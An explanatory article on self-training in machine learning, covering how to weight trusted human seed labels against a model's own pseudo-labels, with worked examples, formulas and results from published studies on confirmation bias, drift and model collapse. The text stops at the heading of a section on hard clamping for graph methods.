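# Weighting trusted human labels against a model's own labels in self-training

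## Seed labels, self-labels and the self-training loop

In self-training, a machine learning model learns partly from labels people supply and partly from labels it produces itself. Self-training is one of the oldest forms of semi-supervised learning, which combines a little labelled data with a lot of unlabelled data. A labelled item is an input together with the answer the model should give, such as a photograph with the word "fox" attached, or a sentence containing the word "plant" with a note that it means a factory here rather than a living thing. An unlabelled item is the input alone. Self-training is appealing mostly because labelling takes human time, sometimes expert time, while unlabelled photographs and sentences are easy to get.

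Self-training combines human labels and model labels in the same training set. The model's labels are usually far more numerous and less reliable, so whoever runs the training has to decide how much more a human label should count. A *seed label*, or trusted label, is one that a human or another source outside the model has given or verified, and that the training treats as more reliable than the model's own. A *self-label*, which most of the literature calls a pseudo-label, is one that the model, or an earlier version of it, has given to an unlabelled item and that the next version trains on.

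### Probabilities and loss

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. For each input it produces one probability per class, and these add up to one: 0.8 for "cat", 0.15 for "fox", 0.05 for "dog". The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that highest probability is the model's confidence. Training adjusts the model so as to lower a loss, a number that grows as the probabilities move away from the labels. The standard loss is cross-entropy:

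loss = − Σ y(c) · log p(c), summed over all classes c

Here p(c) is the model's probability for class c and y(c) is the label's. An ordinary "hard" label has y = 1 for one class and 0 for the others, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the labelled class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. A "soft" label spreads its probability over several classes. The formula does not include where a label came from, so a careful human judgement and a poor guess by an earlier model count equally unless someone adds a weight.

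Most self-training loops use the model's confidence to decide which self-labels to keep, but output probabilities can be badly wrong as estimates of accuracy. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on 600 multiple-choice questions. Before any self-training, its mean confidence was 0.963, but it answered 57% of the questions correctly.

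### The loop, step by step

In outline the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the seed labels.
2. Run it on the unlabelled items.
3. Keep each prediction whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and record it as a self-label.
4. Train a new classifier on the seed labels and self-labels together.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the labels no longer change.

One pass through the loop is a *round*. *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm* (Abney, 2004) describes the loop in roughly this form to analyse a 1995 method for distinguishing word senses. In that version, the model recomputes the self-labels every round, and an item can lose its label if confidence drops. The version in the survey *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) removes an item from the unlabelled pool once it has a self-label, so a mistake from the first round stays in the training set to the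 end.

A low confidence threshold lets in many errors, while a high one relies heavily on a confidence measure that a small labelled sample may have biased, as Amini and colleagues point out. High thresholds also favour items the model already handles well. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) attributed the method's small gains in an experiment on cloud photographs to this effect. A threshold of 0.95 let through visually distinctive skies more readily than ambiguous mixed-cloud scenes, so the self-labels added little new information.

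### One hundred seeds, ten thousand items

Suppose a team has 100 seed labels and 10,000 unlabelled photographs, and the first classifier is 80% accurate. If the team keeps every prediction, the second classifier trains on about 8,000 correct self-labels and 2,000 wrong ones, or 20 wrong labels for every seed label. If the team instead used a confidence threshold to keep only the 5,000 surest predictions, and 95% of those were right, 250 wrong labels would remain. That is still more than two for every seed label, and they would be the errors the model was most confident about.

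If every label counts the same, the seeds supply 100 of the 10,100 terms in the loss, or about 1%. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes the same situation in an image-recognition task with 500 labelled pictures. Each training batch of 100 pictures contains, on average, one with a human label, so the model gets very little correct guidance early in training, when its self-labels are worst.

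Two quantities describe the balance. The *per-label ratio* r is how many times more one seed label counts than one self-label. The *trust weight* is the share of influence that the seeds have as a group, from 0 (the training ignores them) to 1 (only they count). With S seeds and U self-labels,

trust weight = r·S / (r·S + U)

In the example, r = 1 gives a trust weight of 0.01, r = 10 gives 0.09, and r = 100 gives 0.5. It is easy to confuse r with the trust weight when reading papers. Amini and colleagues print a loss that averages over seeds and self-labels separately and then multiplies the self-label average by a factor γ, which makes the trust weight 1/(1 + γ). Setting γ to 1 weights the two groups equally, but in the example each seed then counts a hundred times as much as each self-label.

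### Why self-labels can help at all

Zhu's *Semi-Supervised Learning Literature Survey* says that a model can gain from its own predictions under certain assumptions. The central one is the *cluster assumption*, that similar items tend to share a label. Items that form a dense group then mostly belong to one class, and the boundaries between classes run through sparsely populated regions. If that holds, unlabelled items show where the groups are, and a few seed labels are enough to assign each group a class.

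The assumption also explains how 2,000 wrong labels might do little harm. If the errors are scattered, about four in five of the labels around each one are correct, and a classifier that treats similar photographs alike will follow the majority. If instead the 2,000 errors are all the foxes in the collection, each labelled "cat", the photographs most like each fox carry the same wrong label, so there is no correct majority to override it. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models rewarded by a majority vote over their own answers. Self-made labels can replace verification when errors are rare and specific to single questions, but they should fail where many questions share an error, as with widely held misconceptions.

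The cluster assumption can be false. Zhu gives the example of two classes that overlap so heavily that the true boundary passes through the densest part of the data. A method that looks for a sparse region will then put the boundary in the wrong place, and more unlabelled data will not correct the error. Zhu adds that such a mismatch is hard to detect beforehand.

### Confirmation bias, drift and collapse

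*Confirmation bias* is the model's growing confidence in its own mistakes when it trains on them as labels. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a fox a probability of 0.6 for "cat", and the loop turns this into the hard label "cat". The cross-entropy loss on that photograph is 0.51, and training can lower it only by raising the probability of "cat". In the next round, the classifier may give "cat" a probability of 0.9, making the mistake look like a well-supported label. Arazo and colleagues note that the resulting model tends to resist later change.

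*Drift* is when a model moves, over rounds of self-training, away from what the human labellers meant to teach. A well-documented case is NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, a Carnegie Mellon University system that extracted facts from web pages and retrained on the ones it had accepted. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, started it with 10 to 15 seed examples for each of 123 categories and 55 relations. After 66 rounds it had accepted 242,453 beliefs, roughly a hundred for every seed. Judges checked 100 beliefs from each third of the run and found 90% correct in the first, 71% in the second and 57% in the last. The fall is too large to be explained by sampling chance, but accumulating error may not account for all of it, since such a system probably finds the easy facts first.

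In a well-known error, NELL filed "internet cookies" under baked goods, and more mistakes in that category followed, according to Carnegie Mellon's *NELL*. In Engadget's retelling, *NELL machine learning system could easily beat you at Trivial Pursuit* (2010), NELL soon inferred that one could delete pastries. The team began spending a few minutes every two weeks on corrections.

*Collapse* is the end state in which a loop loses accuracy or variety and no longer recovers. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times and re-weight it to match the results, any face that never came up has no chance of appearing on the new die, or on any die made from its rolls. The chance that at least one face is missing after ten rolls is about 73%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*,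 prove that a loop of this kind, trained only on its own samples, ends with a single outcome. They distinguish an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, from a late one, in which the model bears little resemblance to the original data.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and counted eight definitions of "model collapse", some of which conflict. They also object that many of the most pessimistic results assume that developers discard all earlier data after every round. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, by contrast, describe collapse as generally irreversible and say that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. Neither paper disputes that a model degrades when it is trained repeatedly on its own output without new data from the original source.

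The three faults can occur separately. For example, a model can become more confident in its wrong answers while its accuracy stays the same. Sumit and colleagues trained their model on its own answers for five rounds, and its accuracy barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. Its confidence was adjusted to match its accuracy at the start, but ended about five percentage points above it. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers fell from 87% to 80%. This result comes from one small model and one set of questions, but it is enough to show that a steady accuracy score does not rule out confirmation bias.

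A model can also drift while agreeing with every seed, because the seeds test it only on the examples they cover. If the seeds for baked goods were bread, muffins and croissants, a classifier could label all three correctly in every round while adding browser cookies, and then computer files, to the category. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish drift from collapse using an example from Shumailov and colleagues, in which each round fits a bell curve to samples from the previous round's curve. The curve narrows to a point, which is collapse. Its centre also drifts, on average ever further from the true centre, and this drift, rather than the narrowing, accounts for the growing error.

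### Trusted does not mean correct

These are reasons to give seeds a high trust weight, but seeds are not always right. Some errors are random, as when a tired annotator clicks "dog" for a fox, and these partly cancel as the number of seeds grows. Others are systematic. If the labelling instructions describe any small animal with pointed ears as a cat, every annotator will mislabel foxes in the same way, and collecting more labels will entrench the error.

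The seed labels may also each be correct and still mislead the model, because the sample is unrepresentative. A model trained on a hundred accurately labelled photographs, all taken in daylight, learns little about foxes at night. Amini and colleagues list this bias of tiny samples as one of the two main problems of self-training, along with the compounding of wrong self-labels. A large per-label ratio magnifies all these faults. At r = 100, one wrong seed label has as much weight as a hundred self-labels, including any correct ones for similar photographs.

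### Three positions on the seeds

One option is *hard clamping*, which keeps the seed labels fixed throughout training. In Abney's version of the loop, the manual labels are "indelible", so a seed item keeps its original label whatever the classifier predicts, and only self-labels can change. Hard clamping suits seeds with a strong outside guarantee, such as answers that someone has checked by calculation. However, it doesn't stop self-labels from outweighing the seeds. A hundred indelible labels among 10,000 self-labels still make up only 1% of the loss.

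At the other extreme, the loop uses the seed labels once and then drops them. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyze this for linear regression with more parameters than data points. The first fit uses noisy human labels, and every later fit uses only the previous model's predictions on fresh inputs. Each round removes some of the noise inherited from the first fit, but also some of the signal. Suppose the model has twice as many parameters as data points, and the signal lies in a direction along which the inputs vary 25 times as much as elsewhere. The error inherited from label noise then halves every round, while each fit keeps 25/26 of the signal. After ten rounds, the noise is down to about a thousandth of its initial level, but only 65% of the signal is left. Total error therefore falls at first and later rises, and in the limit the model predicts zero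 for every input. Dropping the seeds makes sense when they are noisy, the pattern in them is strong and the loop will stop early.

Shumailov and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on a small language model. When they kept none of the original text after the first round, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20 to 28. The degradation was minor when they mixed a random 10% of the original text back in at each round. The two runs also differed in how long each model trained, so the gap is not due only to the retained text.

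A middle position gives the seeds extra weight but leaves them open to correction. It suits what is probably the most common case, in which human labels are better than the model's on average but contain errors that other evidence could expose. The simplest version counts each self-label for less than a seed, by an amount that somebody has to choose. Zhu lists this among the remedies for unlabelled data that do harm.

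## Weighting the two kinds of label in the training loss

The simplest way to give human labels more authority without fixing them in place is to weight them in the loss. With S seeds and U self-labels, the loss becomes

L = w · (mean loss on the seeds) + (1 − w) · (mean loss on the self-labels)

where w is the trust weight. Rearranging the earlier formula for the trust weight gives the per-label ratio:

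r = w/(1 − w) · U/S

For the team with 100 seeds and 10,000 self-labels, even w = 0.2 makes each seed count 25 times as much as a self-label. If the team finds a million unlabelled photographs and keeps w at 0.5, r rises from 100 to 10,000. If it keeps r at 100 instead, w falls to 0.01. A published weight therefore means little unless the reader also knows the set sizes and whether the experimenters held w or r fixed.

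Some researchers multiply the mean loss on self-labels by a coefficient, as in the loss that Amini and colleagues give. Others leave the loss unchanged and repeat the human-labeled seeds, either by adding copies to the training set or by reserving places for them in every batch. Averaged over a run, showing a seed five times has much the same effect as multiplying its loss by five. Arazo and colleagues preferred repetition because it corrects the model in frequent small steps, whereas a large multiplier would produce occasional large ones.

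### Which way each label pushes

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class c is p(c) − y(c), the model's probability for that class minus the label's. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, so the push on each score is y(c) − p(c).

Take a photograph of a fox to which the model gives 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "fox" and 0.1 for "dog". The push depends on the label:

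| Label on the photograph | Push on "cat" | Push on "fox" | Push on "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label "fox" | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Soft self-label copying the model's output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard self-label "cat" | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The soft copy has no effect on the model, because the model already matches it. The hard label moves the model further towards its own prediction, and by the same amount whether or not the animal is a cat. This push shrinks as confidence grows (at 0.95 it is +0.05) but never changes sign. Since the gradient doesn't distinguish wrong labels from right ones, hard self-labels help when most of them are right.

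Whether a seed can win against such labels depends on how many of them surround it. Suppose one labelled fox sits among 100 unlabelled foxes so alike that the model gives all 101 the same probability p for "cat", starting at 0.6, with "fox" as the only alternative. The 100 hard self-labels push "cat" up by 100·(1 − p) in total, and the seed pushes it down by r·p. These balance at

p = 100/(100 + r)

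With r = 1, the model ends up assigning every fox a probability p = 0.99 of being a cat. With r = 50, p is 0.67, so the model still labels the foxes "cat". Once r passes 100, p drops below 0.5, the next round labels all the photographs "fox", and the self-labels agree with the seeds from then on. The critical ratio therefore equals the number of self-labels per seed in the group, and a tiny change in r around that value flips the final answer. A group of foxes with no seed has no critical ratio, and raising the weight doesn't correct its labels.

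Soft self-labels behave differently in this example. They resist change within a round but don't push the model towards "cat", so the seed eventually changes the model's prediction. At r = 1, p falls by about 1% of its value per round and drops below one half in the nineteenth round.

In practice, a large neural network can memorise the seed and still classify its neighbours as cats. The difference p − y on the seed is then close to zero, so multiplying it by a large weight has little effect. In *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013), a network trained on 600 labelled handwritten digits had zero error on those digits with or without self-labels. A high trust weight therefore matters most early in training, before the network has fitted the seeds.

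### Getting new information out of a self-label

A model learns nothing from soft labels that exactly match its current output probabilities, while hard labels made from its top predictions reinforce those predictions, right or wrong. Most practical methods use labels somewhere between the two, or labels that differ from the model's current output for a good reason.

Sharpening is an option between soft and hard labels. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a "temperature" below 1, and rescales the results to add up to one. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022) give the general formula in *CLS* and note that it becomes hard labelling as T approaches zero. With T = 0.5, the fox photograph's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The push on "cat" is +0.18, a bit under half that of the hard label.

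Some sharpening helps, but too much raises the error. Arazo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 500 seed labels. They used soft self-labels and added two penalties to the loss, one on spread-out predictions, which also has a sharpening effect, and one on putting too many images in the same class. With the class-balance penalty at 0.8, sharpening penalties of 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 2 gave errors of 23.5%, 13.7%, 14.7% and 25.9%. With the class-balance penalty at 0.1, the strongest sharpening penalty gave an error of 84%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

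Another approach is to use a confidence threshold to drop the pushes most likely to be wrong. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) keeps a self-label only if the model's confidence is at least 0.95. If the model trained on the same image it had labelled, it would learn very little, because the push from such a label is at most 0.05. FixMatch therefore uses two versions of each image. The model labels a lightly altered version, flipped or shifted by a few pixels, and then trains on a heavily distorted one. If the model labels an image "fox" but gives the distorted version only a 0.5 probability of being a fox, the hard label produces a push of 0.5. The new information comes from the assumption that distortion doesn't change what the picture shows.

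Sohn and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images, where it had an error of 4.84%. When they used lightly altered images for training as well as for self-labelling, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, which is close to guessing. Lowering the confidence threshold far enough reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points, while raising it to 0.97 or 0.99 did little harm. They concluded that the quality of self-labels matters more than their quantity. These comparisons used a single choice of 250 labelled images, so the small differences are weak evidence, but the fall to 12% is hard to attribute to chance.

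A threshold either keeps a self-label or discards it, whereas Yao and colleagues multiply each self-label's loss by one minus the normalised entropy of the prediction, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. A two-class prediction of 0.99 against 0.01 gets a weight of 0.92, and one of 0.55 against 0.45 gets 0.007. Both approaches rely on confidence indicating whether a label is correct, so either would let through many wrong answers from a model as overconfident as the one Sumit and colleagues tested. Later methods use the trusted labels to learn a weight for each example.

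Thresholds also can't make up for a model that is too weak to begin with. *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) tested FixMatch on bird photographs, with 15% of the images labelled, and increased the number of species from 10 to 200. As species were added, the self-labels became less accurate and test accuracy fell rapidly.

Labels can also differ from the model's current output because an older version of the model supplied them, in which case even soft labels push the model. Sohn and colleagues list two well-known methods of this kind: Temporal Ensembling, which uses the model from earlier in training, and Mean Teacher, which uses a running average of the model's parameters. If the current model gives "cat" 0.7 and the older teacher gave it 0.6, the push on "cat" is −0.1. An older teacher therefore slows the correction of old mistakes as much as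 it slows the growth of new ones.

In *Enhancing Self-Training Methods*, Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues (2023) compared hard and soft labels from a teacher trained in the previous round. On CIFAR-10, soft labels gave 86.9% accuracy and hard labels gave 85.2%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, self-training lowered accuracy from the 63.9% that the first teacher reached with human labels alone to 62.2% with soft labels and 59.2% with hard ones.

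The difference can also come from a second model. In *Effective Self-Training for Parsing*, McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006) used a parser, a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence, to propose 50 structures for each sentence. A separate program, the reranker, chose among them using over a million features that the parser didn't have. The researchers then retrained the parser on about 40,000 human-annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and many machine-parsed newspaper sentences.

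Adding a million sentences labelled with the parser's own first choices lowered its score from 90.3 to 90.0. Labelling the same sentences with the reranker's choices instead raised the score to 90.8, so the gain came from labels that sometimes contradicted the parser. The reranker had also learnt from human annotation, so its labels added no new human knowledge, but it used that annotation in a way the parser could not.

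McClosky and colleagues also gave the human sentences more weight, in effect by copying them. They counted each one once, three times or five times, and scores levelled off at a higher value with the larger weights. They chose to count each human sentence five times (r = 5) alongside 1.75 million machine-parsed sentences, which raises the trust weight from about 0.02 to about 0.10. The full system's score on the final test rose from 91.3 to 92.1. Five was the largest weight they plotted, so the best value may have been higher.

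### When unlabelled data pull the wrong way

In the parsing experiment, the self-labels were good and a mild weight was enough. Nigam, McCallum and colleagues (2000) studied a harder case in *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents Using EM*, where the model's assumptions about the data are wrong. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which learns how often each word occurs in each class and treats the words in a document as independent, using expectation-maximisation (EM). EM alternates between giving every unlabelled document a soft label from the current classifier and re-estimating the word frequencies from all the documents. In the re-estimation, a document labelled 0.7 "course" counts as seven-tenths of a course page.

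The soft labels here change the model even though they copy its output, because naive Bayes fits the words as well as the labels. In one run on pages from university websites, the classifier started with one labelled page per class, and its best predictors of a course page were words from one particular course, such as "artificial", "prolog" and "dartmouth". After two iterations with 2,500 unlabelled pages, the best predictors were words like "lecture", "homework" and "exam". Accuracy rose from 50% to 71% by the time the procedure converged.

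The same mechanism can make a good classifier worse. When unlabelled documents greatly outnumber labelled ones, EM mostly groups documents by vocabulary, and the labelled ones do little more than determine which class each group is assigned. Accuracy falls if the groups don't match the classes. With 240 labelled web pages, naive Bayes reached 81% accuracy without any unlabelled data and 79% with 2,500 unlabelled pages, which supplied 91% of the total weight.

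Nigam and colleagues' remedy, EM-λ, multiplies every count from an unlabelled document by a factor λ between 0 and 1, so the per-label ratio r is 1/λ. They chose λ by leaving out each labelled page in turn and checking how well a model trained without it predicted its label. With 240 labelled pages, this procedure gave the unlabelled pages 5% of the total weight, which corresponds to r of roughly 200. Accuracy rose to 82%, a clear improvement on ordinary EM but not a statistically significant difference from naive Bayes alone, so with this many labels the weighting mainly kept the unlabelled pages from reducing accuracy.

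With only four labelled pages, adding unlabelled pages at full weight raised accuracy from 40% to 55%. The best weight on the unlabelled pages was high with 40 labelled pages, intermediate with 80 and low with 200. When human labels are scarce, even a badly fitting model gains from extra data, but as labels accumulate, the misfit becomes the larger problem. The smallest labelled sets can gain the most from unlabelled data, but they also give the least information for choosing λ.

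The confidence of the soft labels also matters. On newsgroup posts, adding a few unlabelled documents to a small labelled set made the classifier worse, while adding many made it better. Nigam and colleagues suspect that naive Bayes produces probabilities very close to 0 or 1 because it treats words as independent. Its soft labels would then be hard labels in practice, and a few of them would give an uneven picture of the data that only a larger sample would smooth out.

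Reducing the weight on unlabelled articles limits the harm they do without fixing its cause, a model that fits the data poorly. Nigam and colleagues also tried improving the model. Their task was to separate news articles on one topic, such as shipping, from everything else, which covered 89 topics that no single list of word frequencies describes well. For shipping, the score at which precision and recall are equal was 44.3 with labelled articles only and 34.1 after ordinary EM added unlabelled ones. When they let the "everything else" class contain several sub-topics, the score was 51.2 without unlabelled articles and 52.5 with them. They picked the number of sub-topics with hindsight, so these last two scores are somewhat optimistic. Still, the unlabelled articles that lowered the first model's score by ten points did not harm the better model, even at full weight.

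### Changing the weight during training

A fixed weight treats self-labels the same throughout training, although they usually improve as it goes on. Lee's method starts with the seeds alone and gradually brings in the self-labels. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) identifies this method as the first use of pseudo-labelling in deep learning for images and describes most later semi-supervised techniques as improvements on it.

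Lee's loss is the mean loss on the seeds plus α times the mean loss on the self-labels, which are hard labels that the network recomputes at every update. In the basic version, α is zero for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data), then rises linearly to 3 at epoch 600 and stays there. The trust weight therefore starts at 1, passes 0.5 at around epoch 267 and ends at 0.25. At that point the self-labels together have three times the weight of the seeds, but each seed still counts about 200 times as much as a self-label because there are only 100 seeds and roughly 59,000 unlabelled digits.

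With 100 seeds, the error on handwritten digits fell from 21.9% to 16.2%, and with 3,000 seeds it fell from 3.7% to 2.8%. Lee explains that a large α disturbs learning even on the labelled digits, while a small α wastes the unlabelled data, but reports no run with a constant α. The results therefore show that the method works as a whole, but not how much the schedule contributes.

*Training from a Better Start Point* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2022) gives more direct evidence that early mistakes matter. It trains a descendant of FixMatch on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped groups of points. The final self-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 seeds per class but much worse with 2, so confirmation bias grew abruptly rather than in proportion to the reduction in seeds. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, the model corrected few of its remaining errors.

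Wen and colleagues then improved the self-labels for five epochs by adding labels from a separate clustering of the points. Doing this at the start helped more than doing it a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. They did not change the weight, but the result supports the reasoning behind a rising schedule, which is that a model has fewer mistakes to undo if it trains on few self-labels while they are at their worst.

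FixMatch keeps the coefficient at 1 throughout training, so its loss is the seed mean plus the self-label mean. The self-label mean divides by the number of *all* unlabelled images in the batch, including those the threshold rejects, so if the model keeps a share k of them, the trust weight is 1/(1 + k). Early in training, almost no images reach 0.95 confidence, so the trust weight is close to 1. It falls towards 0.5 as the model becomes more confident. Sohn and colleagues found a rising coefficient unnecessary and suggest that the threshold has the same effect. Unlike Lee's schedule, which depends on how long training has run, this shift depends on the model's confidence, so an overconfident model will give its own labels more weight too soon.

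FixMatch keeps the per-label ratio constant at U/S. With ten seeds, one per class, and 50,000 unlabelled images, each seed counts 5,000 times as much as a self-label, so the choice of seeds greatly affects accuracy. Sohn and colleagues reached a median accuracy of 78% with ten images that were highly typical of their classes. Ten moderately typical images gave 65%, and ten outliers gave 10%, no better than guessing. All of these labels came from the same human-labelled collection, so the gap reflects how representative the seeds were.

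### How much weight is too much

Arazo and colleagues made the clearest measurements of the trade-off in 2019. Of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, they held back 5,000 for validation and kept the labels of either 500 or 4,000 of the rest. They trained the network on batches of 100 images, using its own soft labels, which were updated after each epoch. They also used mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by blending two images and their labels in random proportions.

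With 500 seeds, plain self-training had an error of 52.4%. Mixup alone brought it down to 32.1%, and guaranteeing at least 16 seeds per batch, without mixup, brought it down to 35.1%. The two together gave 13.7%. Arazo and colleagues then varied the minimum. Treating the minimum as the actual number of seeds in a batch, it converts into the two quantities used here as follows (44,500 images are unlabelled in the first case and 41,000 in the second):

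| Minimum seeds per batch of 100 | Trust weight | r with 500 seeds | Error with 500 seeds | r with 4,000 seeds | Error with 4,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 or 0.09 | 1 | 32.10% | 1 | 7.16% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 8 | 13.14% | 1 | 7.18% |
| 16 | 0.16 | 17 | 13.68% | 2 | 6.90% |
| 32 | 0.32 | 42 | 14.58% | 5 | 7.06% |
| 64 | 0.64 | 158 | 19.40% | 18 | 8.20% |

Increasing the number of seeds per batch from about one to eight cut the error by more than half. The differences between 8 and 32 are small enough to be noise, since these are single figures without error bars, but the error clearly rose at 64. With 4,000 seeds, a random batch already contains about nine, so a minimum of eight changes nothing, and a minimum of 64 is worse than none. A minimum of 64 was also worse than none on CIFAR-100 with 4,000 seeds, where the error was 41.8% with no minimum, 38.8% with a minimum of 16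 and 46.3% with 64.

The harm begins at a similar trust weight in both columns but at very different per-label ratios. A ratio of 17 is close to the best with 500 seeds, while 18 is too high with 4,000. Copying the trust weight from one dataset to another would therefore have worked better here than copying the ratio. Too many seeds in a batch probably hurt because the network trains on the same few hundred images repeatedly, while most of the batch provides no information about the other 44,500.

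Weighting alone did not eliminate confirmation bias. With 500 seeds and at least 16 of them in each training batch, a Wide ResNet had an error of 29.5%, against 13.7% for the original network design. Arazo and colleagues report that the Wide ResNet failed to learn the seeds properly while fitting wrong self-labels. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training and using more varied image distortions reduced its error to 10.9%.

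In a later experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the weight had almost no effect on accuracy. They used the loss at the start of this section with w = 0.5 and filled a fixed share of each batch with seeds. On CIFAR-10, with 4,000 seeds and 42,000 unlabelled images, this raised the trust weight from 0.09 to 0.5 and r from 1 to about 10. Accuracy rose from 87.45% to 87.61%. On a set of house-number photographs, with 1,000 seeds and 70,000 unlabelled images, r rose from 1 to 70 and accuracy rose from 81.55% to 81.68%.

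The two results are compatible. Arazo and colleagues' network began labelling images after a ten-epoch warm-up, when it had barely learnt the seeds. Each of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' students started from the parameters of an earlier model that had trained on the same seeds for hundreds of epochs. Such a model has probably already fitted the seeds, so they contribute little to the gradient and changing their weight has little effect. Improving the self-labels then helps more than improving the weight. Replacing a plain confidence threshold with one based on corrected probabilities, together with a new way of sampling self-labels, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 88.5%.

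### The best weight in a simple case

A small calculation shows why the best weight lies between the extremes and what it depends on. Suppose the team wants to estimate a single number, the share of its photographs that show foxes. Estimate A uses only the seeds. It is right on average and has variance v_A. Estimate B uses only the self-labels, and has variance v_B and a bias b, meaning that it is off by b on average. The team combines them as w·A + (1 − w)·B. If the errors of A and B are independent, the expected squared error is

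w²·v_A + (1 − w)²·(b² + v_B)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (b² + v_B) / (b² + v_B + v_A)

If the true share is one half, a single yes-or-no label has variance 0.25. With 100 seeds, v_A is 0.0025, and with 10,000 self-labels, v_B is 0.000025. The answer then depends almost entirely on the bias:

| Bias of the self-labels | Best trust weight | Best per-label ratio | Number of seeds the 10,000 self-labels are worth |
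|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 101 | 99 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 401 | 25 |

The last column shows how many human labels would give an equally accurate estimate. At a bias of five percentage points, 10,000 self-labels are as useful as 99 human labels. Adding more self-labels could never raise that number above 100, because averaging more of them reduces random error but not bias.

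Writing σ² for the variance of a single label, the best per-label ratio simplifies to

r = 1 + U·b²/σ²

In this simple case, the best r doesn't depend on the number of seeds. A team that collects more seeds should therefore keep r the same and let the trust weight rise, but it should raise r if it collects more self-labels of the same quality. The advice about seeds agrees with Nigam and colleagues' finding that unlabelled documents should get a smaller share as labelled ones accumulate. It doesn't match Arazo and colleagues' results, where the best ratio was lower with 4,000 seeds than with 500. However, their self-labels came from a better model in the 4,000-seed case, and r should be smaller when b is smaller.

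The formula also suggests that an approximate weight is usually good enough. At a bias of 0.05, choosing 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 16%. Counting every label equally, which makes w about 0.01, nearly doubles it. Arazo and colleagues' measurements have the same general shape, with a wide flat stretch in the middle and a steep rise when the seeds have almost no weight.

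The bias b is harder to estimate. The team could compare human and model labels on 100 photographs, but if the two disagree on 20 of them, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.045. That is too large to tell a bias of 0.01 from one of 0.05, so the defensible trust weights run from 0.05 to 0.5 or beyond. The photographs would have to be ones the model hadn't trained on, or the comparison would make it look better than it is. The bias may also differ by class. If the labels are nearly unbiased for dogs but badly biased for foxes, no single w suits both.

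Learning theory gives a more general version of the same trade-off. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues (2007), in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, study a learner with a large but inaccurate dataset and a small one from the domain it is meant for, and prove limits on its error when it minimises a weighted mix of the two losses. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, extend this work and show that the best mix depends on the distance between the two domains, the size of each dataset and the complexity of the models available to the learner. The resulting guarantee is at least as tight as one for using only the small dataset or for weighting the two equally. The distance between domains corresponds roughly to b. The theory concerns data from two different places, such as reviews of books and of kitchen equipment, so applying it to self-labels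 is an analogy.

The analogy and the formula are both weakest on independence. The model that produced the self-labels learnt from the seeds, so it inherits their accidents. If the 100 seeds happen to include too many foxes, the model will probably see too many foxes elsewhere, and both estimates will be too high together. With a covariance c between the two errors, the best weight becomes

w = (b² + v_B − c) / (b² + v_B + v_A − 2c)

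A positive covariance moves the weight further towards whichever estimate was already better. The variance of the self-labels is also larger than the table assumes, because 10,000 labels from one model are not independent. In the extreme case, where the self-labels reproduce the seeds' error exactly and add some bias of their own, the best trust weight is 1 and the self-labels get no weight.

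## Soft clamping: trusted labels on a similarity graph

A trust weight in the loss treats all seeds alike, including a seed whose label differs from those of all similar items. Graph methods compare each seed with the items around it, so they can keep one seed's label and change another's. They are also simple enough that one can calculate exactly when they will change a wrong seed's label.

### From items to a graph

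Every item, labelled or not, becomes a node, and an edge joins two items with a weight that grows with their similarity. A common choice is

w_ij = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ²)

where d_ij is the distance between the features of items i and j, and σ sets how quickly similarity fades. With σ = 1, two items at distance 1 get a weight of 0.61 and two at distance 3 get 0.01. Many implementations keep only the edges to each item's nearest 15 or 20 neighbours.

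With two classes, a "cat" seed starts at +1, a "fox" seed at −1 and an unlabelled photograph at 0. In *label propagation*, each unlabelled node takes the weighted average of its neighbours' values, and this repeats until the values settle. The sign of the final value gives the class. A photograph unlike any seed can still get the right label if a chain of intermediate photographs connects it to one.

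### Hard clamping

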